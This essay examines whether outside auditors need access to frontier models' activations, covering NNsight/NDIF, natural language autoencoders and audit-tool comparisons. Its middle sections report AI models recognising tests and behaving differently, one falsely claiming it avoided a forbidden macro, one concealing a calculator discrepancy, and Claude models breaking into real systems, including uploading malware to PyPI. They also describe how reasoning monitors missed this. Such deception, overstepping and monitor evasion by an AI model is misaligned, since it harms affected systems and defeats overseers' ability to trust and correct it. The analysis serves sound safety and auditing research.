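A university that can download a large model may not be able to run it. A model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of graphics-chip memory at two bytes per weight, so it has to be split across several machines, and the researcher has to design the experiment around the split. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) found signs that such obstacles affect which models researchers study. Among 184 interpretability papers that used open-weight models, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored under 40%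 on the MMLU exam, although much better models were available to download.

Researchers can send experiments to a hosted model using NNsight, a software library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded. In one example, a researcher uses three lines of code to set three neurons in layer 16 of the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to a value of 10. Instead of running the code immediately, NNsight records it as a graph of operations, noting which of the model's values the experiment reads and which it replaces. It sends the graph to NDIF as a small file. NDIF carries out the operations at the right points while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In this example, the change makes Llama produce "lie" instead of "truth" after the words "The truth is the".

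Many researchers can share one loaded model this way, and only the results travel over the network. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others on request, including training checkpoints. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and students who have a US affiliation or collaborator. People with their own hardware can use the library anywhere.

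### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, and by an average of 8 points on its index. The figure in months is rough, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, which scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap.

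The lag also depends on the task. Later tests listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that describes its data as imperfect, argues that public benchmarks underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

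Even if the lag were zero, the two models could reach the same answers in different ways, and a benchmark compares only the answers. Chlenski and colleagues tested for such differences in eleven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They gave each model 3,270 passages with yes-or-no questions, then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's preference for one answer changed. If deleting the second sentence changes one model's answer and deleting the fifth changes another's, the two models relied on different evidence.

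The team measured agreement between models with r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. Between open-weight and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the preferences themselves but 0.40 for the effects of deleting sentences. Agreement on the effects was highest, at 0.83, between two 70-billion-weight Llama models, which suggests that a closely related model is a much better substitute than an unrelated one with similar scores.

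The gap between 0.67 and 0.40 overstates the difference, though, because much of the agreement on preferences was agreement about whether the answer was yes or no. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, agreement was sometimes higher for the effects of deletions than for preferences. This weakens the claim that models agree on answers while disagreeing on reasons. It doesn't make open-weight models good substitutes, because 0.40 is still low.

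The team could look inside the open-weight models to see where they diverged. Deleting a sentence moves a model's final vector by some distance in some direction. The distance correlated fairly well across models, with a median r² of 0.84, but how far the movement pointed towards "yes" or "no" correlated poorly, at 0.20. The models' attention patterns were very similar, at 0.90, but were almost no use for predicting which sentences mattered in another model. An attention pattern shared by five open-weight models would therefore probably not explain a closed model.

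These experiments used short classification tasks, and none of the closed models is among today's strongest. They also tested only what a model's answers depend on, not its full mechanism. Agreement on mechanisms could be better or worse for Claude or GPT-5, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can make the comparison.

### Interfaces for outside researchers

A developer could let outsiders experiment on activations while it kept the weights, much as NDIF does with public models. Bucknall and Trager considered this in 2023 but didn't recommend it, because they thought letting researchers inspect or modify activations was too sensitive, particularly while the methods were so immature. One interviewee said no interpretability technique was ready for the largest models. Their proposed "research API" would instead provide token scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models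 and more information about training.

The argument that the methods are immature is now much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic have since trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and Claude, and Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release checks on Opus 4.6. Bucknall and Trager expected access to internals to matter more if the methods improved, but their concern about sensitivity still applies.

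Other proposals asked for more access from the start. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) says outside scrutiny may need activations, attention patterns and older versions of models, among other things. GovAI suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than customers get. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended an access programme run through an independent intermediary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out access options for outside safety testers.

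An interface could also keep most of the numbers secret. A researcher could send labelled prompts, have the developer's server train a probe on the activations, and receive only the probe's accuracy. OpenMined, which works on privacy technology, has proposed that auditors write their code against a mock version of a system and the developer then run it on the real one. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought that researchers could trace causes inside a model without seeing exact values, but another replied that the results would still reveal a good deal about the model's architecture.

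Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present NNsight as a technical standard for this kind of access. The main technical problem of running experiments on a remote model seems to be solved, but NDIF hosts models whose weights are already public. A closed developer would also have to check each experiment before running it, because code that is allowed to save any activation could be used to copy all of them.

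In April 2026, NDIF's website said that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, unlike NDIF, give only black-box access. NDIF benefits from this contrast, but any paying customer could easily check the claim. Developers may privately give a few outsiders more access, but that would not help researchers in general.

One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* gives a reason to expect better interfaces. As AI companies grow, they will want to rely less on trusting their own staff, so they will need internal tools that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's login. Extending those tools to outside researchers should then cost relatively little. The commenter also thinks it plausible that companies will restrict their best models to a shrinking group of employees, which would exclude even most of their own researchers.

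## What independent access to frontier internals would add

Some of the evidence that a frontier model is safe comes from its activations. Usually only the developer can produce or check that evidence, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result. Advocates of outside access conclude that independent auditors should be able to examine the activations too. Their argument depends most on the claim that activations provide safety evidence, because auditors would have no reason to examine them if they never changed a safety judgement.

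Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) brought this argument into AI policy in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They connected white-box access with fine-tuning and adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a model misbehave, as well as with interpretability, so their case doesn't rest only on reading activations. Casper was skeptical of Anthropic's tools and criticized its sparse autoencoders that May. Benjamin Bucknall, a co-author, had opposed giving access to activations to researchers in general, but an audit by a few people under contract carries less risk.

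*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (October 2024) argued that every audit needs at least black-box access, and examined when stronger access is necessary. Black-box audits work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks, and the paper described their results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That guarantee fails if the model can detect that it is being audited.

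### Tests that the model recognises

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the clearest case of work on a model's internals changing a safety result. Its misbehaviour appeared in tests only after Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction representing "being tested" from its internal activations. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, has more than 20 pages on white-box investigations.

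The team also compared the model's representations at different stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that representations of "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were active when Sonnet read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, Sonnet mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. A customer has only the finished model, so they could not have found this change by prompting.

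Sonnet's ability to recognise tests probably doesn't explain most of its good scores. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved in situations that could just as easily arise in real use, with no sign that they were tests. He still expects that recognising tests had some effect, including in places where the system card doesn't mention one.

Anthropic didn't trust some of the test results for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company declined to publish full results for three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku's output often identified these scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected, based on those runs, that the model also recognised them in other runs without saying so.

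### Putting activations into words

With natural language autoencoders, Anthropic could look for the silent cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used two stages to train one network that describes an activation and another that rebuilds the activation from the description.

They began by giving Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asking it what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The first network learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the second learned to produce activations from the summaries. Without this preparation, some early runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstructions kept improving. After it, the first network practised on new activations and received, in essence, the reward

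−‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. Descriptions that led to smaller errors became more likely, and the second network got better at rebuilding at the same time.

The team measures progress as 1 minus the ratio of the pair's reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The networks typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and finished at 0.6 to 0.8. The reward does not depend directly on whether a description is true.

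To measure evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. A second model graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with that model on 97% of them.

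Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports the main results. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, although Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share. Across 16 evaluations, 10 had rates above 5%, and in seven of those Claude never mentioned a test.

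Because a single description is enough to count a transcript as aware, even rare false alarms can inflate the measure. If each of 50 descriptions had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least in that setting. Among 50 internal coding sessions used for comparison, the method flagged two, and both turned out to be about designing evaluations. Deciding what counts as awareness is a harder problem. Some descriptions for SWE-bench were only about the task matching the benchmark's format, and a model can recognise a well-known set of coding problems without suspecting that anyone is testing its honesty.

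### How Anthropic checked the measurements

Nobody can observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so the team changed things that ought to affect that belief and checked whether the measurements changed. Steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised the measured rate of awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. This worked even on two exams where Claude never mentioned a test. The team also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. In one, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help with the result. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

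The measure therefore changes in the expected direction, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude assigns a 20% probability to being tested. On the blackmail scenario, the method detected less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to catch a remark in a response thousands of tokens long.

The researchers checked some individual findings with other methods, including one case where the internals made the model look better than the transcript did. They rigged a calculator to return 492 when the answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't tell the user that the calculator had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to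 deceive. An attribution graph also showed that an answer ending in 91, computed before the calculator ran, outweighed the calculator's 492.

In other cases the descriptions made the model look worse. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a line to its code saying it had not. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. Such descriptions give investigators useful leads, but all the cross-checks came from the company that built both the model and the tool.

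### Investigating attacks on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In July, the company had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

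Most of the evidence for the change came from behavioural experiments. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and 15 outside machines installed it. The investigators showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence Mythos had encountered, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while Mythos had clearly said so for only about 1% during the incident.

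They also replayed the transcript from just before Mythos committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line of output stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

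The activations added less. Mythos explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions of the activations included a claim that something was real, which the nearby text did not. A second tool, the template lens, compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word. Signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more common when Mythos called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in similar text (8.2%). Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves and says they only weakly suggest a mismatch between what Mythos wrote and what it represented. It trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than either tool.

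Someone without access to the models' activations could have reached much the same verdict, but an ordinary customer could not, because the experiments required the incident transcripts and models running without their usual safeguards. One of the models was an internal research version that nobody outside Anthropic can use. That model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but in replays it stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can at least read what happened.

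Anthropic tested new monitors that look for dangerous behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's on Mythos 5.2 suggest that later models may give such monitors less to read. These findings are reasons to rely less on written reasoning, the main alternative to white-box evidence, but they don't show that white-box evidence is any more reliable.

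Anthropic had full access to its own models but got no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It had never tested them on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. An outside auditor with the same access might also have missed the misalignment unless they had thought of a different test.

### Whether the descriptions are true

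Critics of the method focus on its reward. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reward doesn't penalise false additions. If "the user is a Russian doctor" and "the user is a Russian lawyer" lead to the same rebuilt activation, they get the same score, whichever is true. The problem comes from the objective, so using a larger model doesn't remove it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) first tested, using 40 conversations, whether a model could pick the true description of an activation over descriptions of other activations. The model chose correctly in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four false claims added, it chose correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can contain enough to single out one activation from many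 and still be wrong about the detail an investigator cares about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this distinction in its title.

Anthropic's own results are a little more encouraging. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this doesn't reliably identify the false claims. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers considered these patterns when reading the descriptions. But they could test accuracy only for claims about the text the model had read. Claims about what the model was thinking matter most in an audit, and there is no record to check them against.

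Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found another reason to distrust the training score. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for 500 steps. Scores on every test of usefulness improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but scores on some of the tests got worse. One of these tests checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had solved without showing its working. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using the same reward throughout training made them vague.

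This work supports the objection that open-weight models are enough for developing methods, since both the flaw in the reward and a partial remedy are visible on a small public model. But Bazzani and Mossing also show that results on such models don't always apply to frontier models. Qwen could identify an essay writer's native language better from the descriptions than from the essay itself, so for Qwen this task is a good test of whether the method reveals knowledge the model can't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone, so the same test would reveal little about its hidden knowledge. Results on Qwen also can't establish how often the descriptions of Claude's activations are wrong.

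Anthropic already uses the method in its audits before release. As long as it does, the method's error rate on Claude is part of the safety case, and outsiders would need access to measure it. That is a reason to give them access even though the evidence is unreliable and regulators in particular might mistake a fluent paragraph for an accurate account of the model's thinking.

### White-box and black-box tools compared

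Researchers compare auditing tools by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking an AI agent to find it. Anthropic used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit a fictional list of biases in the systems that score AI responses. The training made the model put chocolate in every recipe, among dozens of other oddities. The agent succeeded if it found their common cause. With natural language autoencoders, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without them, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

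That is a large relative gain from a very low starting point. In the same study, an agent that could search the model's first round of training data often found the planted documents quickly, and the autoencoder added nothing. An auditor who could get only one of the two might do better with the training data than with the activations, at least when a document in the data explains the behaviour.

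*AuditBench* (2026) is less favourable to white-box tools. Its agents looked for 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, always with ordinary access to the model and sometimes with an extra tool. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models, but the rate stayed at roughly 34% in another. The best black-box tools, which gave the agents extra help questioning the model, beat all the white-box ones.

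Planted behaviours may differ from those models pick up in ordinary training, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied unplanned ones. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it said the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

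The team collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but those from natural language autoencoders explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did. Three of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, so the result is unfavourable to their employer's tools.

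An auditor with black-box access can test whether renaming an input changes a model's answer by renaming it, so the objection that behavioural tests are enough is correct for questions like this. However, the team let its agents only read activations, not steer the model, because an agent that could intervene would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Steering exposed the problem with Sonnet 4.5's tests, so the comparison provides little evidence about the case where internals have helped most.

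Black-box audits have failed too. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party under certain conditions. None of five fixed black-box techniques found this loyalty unless the auditor already knew which party the model favoured, and automated conversations with the models didn't reveal it either. White-box tools might also have missed it.

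Overall, white-box tools had a modest and uneven advantage in these comparisons, and none on some tasks. Most of the comparisons used models much weaker than the frontier, with no reason to behave differently under audit. For models that do recognise tests, the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and it is still uncertain how much this recognition matters. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. An outsider could test some of that by making prompts more realistic, but could not check what the model represents without access to its internals.

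### What the developer decides alone

Outsiders can't always check a developer's claims about a model's behaviour through its public service. In one of Fraser-Taliente's experiments, Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number but was also given a hint that it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers then used edited descriptions to steer it back towards odd ones. They report that the behaviour is fragile and doesn't seem to appear in the public version of the model, so a customer who repeated the experiment might not see it.

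Even an honest developer's choices can affect the result. In the chocolate experiment, the output of autoencoders trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never the systems that score responses. The output of those trained just before the midpoint did mention these systems. The team had picked the earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant representation there, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know. The team also revised the rules for judging a win, to give credit when an agent found the cause through the model's internals. Both decisions are defensible, and the paper reports them. But the people who made them had also invented the method, and an independent team might have decided differently.

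Anthropic publishes a good deal that reflects badly on it, including the reversal of its July account. This is some evidence that its reports are honest, but readers can't tell what it has left out. That doubt is stronger for developers that publish less about their models' internals.

Compute is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Training a natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or 576 chip-hours. For Claude, which outsiders can't copy, the training would have to happen on the developer's machines. Reading activations is also slow because each one takes about 500 tokens to describe. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor could borrow the developer's autoencoder, but would then depend on a tool the developer had trained. Probes and steering vectors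 take far less compute, and an auditor with access to activations could build them independently.

Independent auditors' skill is hard to judge because few people outside the laboratories have audited a frontier model through its activations, and they can hardly gain the experience without access. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have said that the laboratories' willingness to share access and information limits METR's work more than its capacity or expertise does. Security is a reason to limit the number of auditors and keep the weights on the developer's servers, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a few vetted, supervised auditors.

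### What outsiders can obtain now

Government testers depend on the developer's consent. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions than customers face, removing its security safeguards and deliberately allowing internet access. On 4 August, the institute reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. A month later, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither account mentions access to the models' activations.

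METR has had unusually close access to Anthropic's evidence. It reviewed an unredacted company report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and agreed with the assessment. This let METR examine Anthropic's arguments in detail, which is different from taking its own measurements. For the 2026 incidents, METR has an initial eight-week agreement that covers a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention activations. The review was useful before it had properly begun. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed, and then discovered the fourth incident.

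Also in September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators within the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators working inside a laboratory would be well placed to examine activations, but only if their terms allow it.

US state law does little to guarantee independent access to model internals. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give those evaluators a right to access the model's activations.

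The European Union has gone much further. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when other information isn't enough to tell whether the developer has followed the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 92* doesn't mention activations, but it lets the Commission request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and fine a developer that refuses.

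The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) come close to naming interpretability methods. The Commission may ask for the weights, and for access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". For a language model, that would naturally cover reading and overwriting activations, and would therefore allow probing, steering and patching. The Commission can be given as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would stop the company from learning which tests to prepare for.

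All of this is optional. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission could decide that an API is enough. The rules also serve regulators rather than science. Outside experts must keep sensitive information confidential and can take part only if the Commission appoints them, so a university researcher who doubts a published claim about Claude gains no right to check it.

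When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider METR's agreement with Anthropic when judging METR's independence, even though the work is giving METR experience that few other outsiders have.
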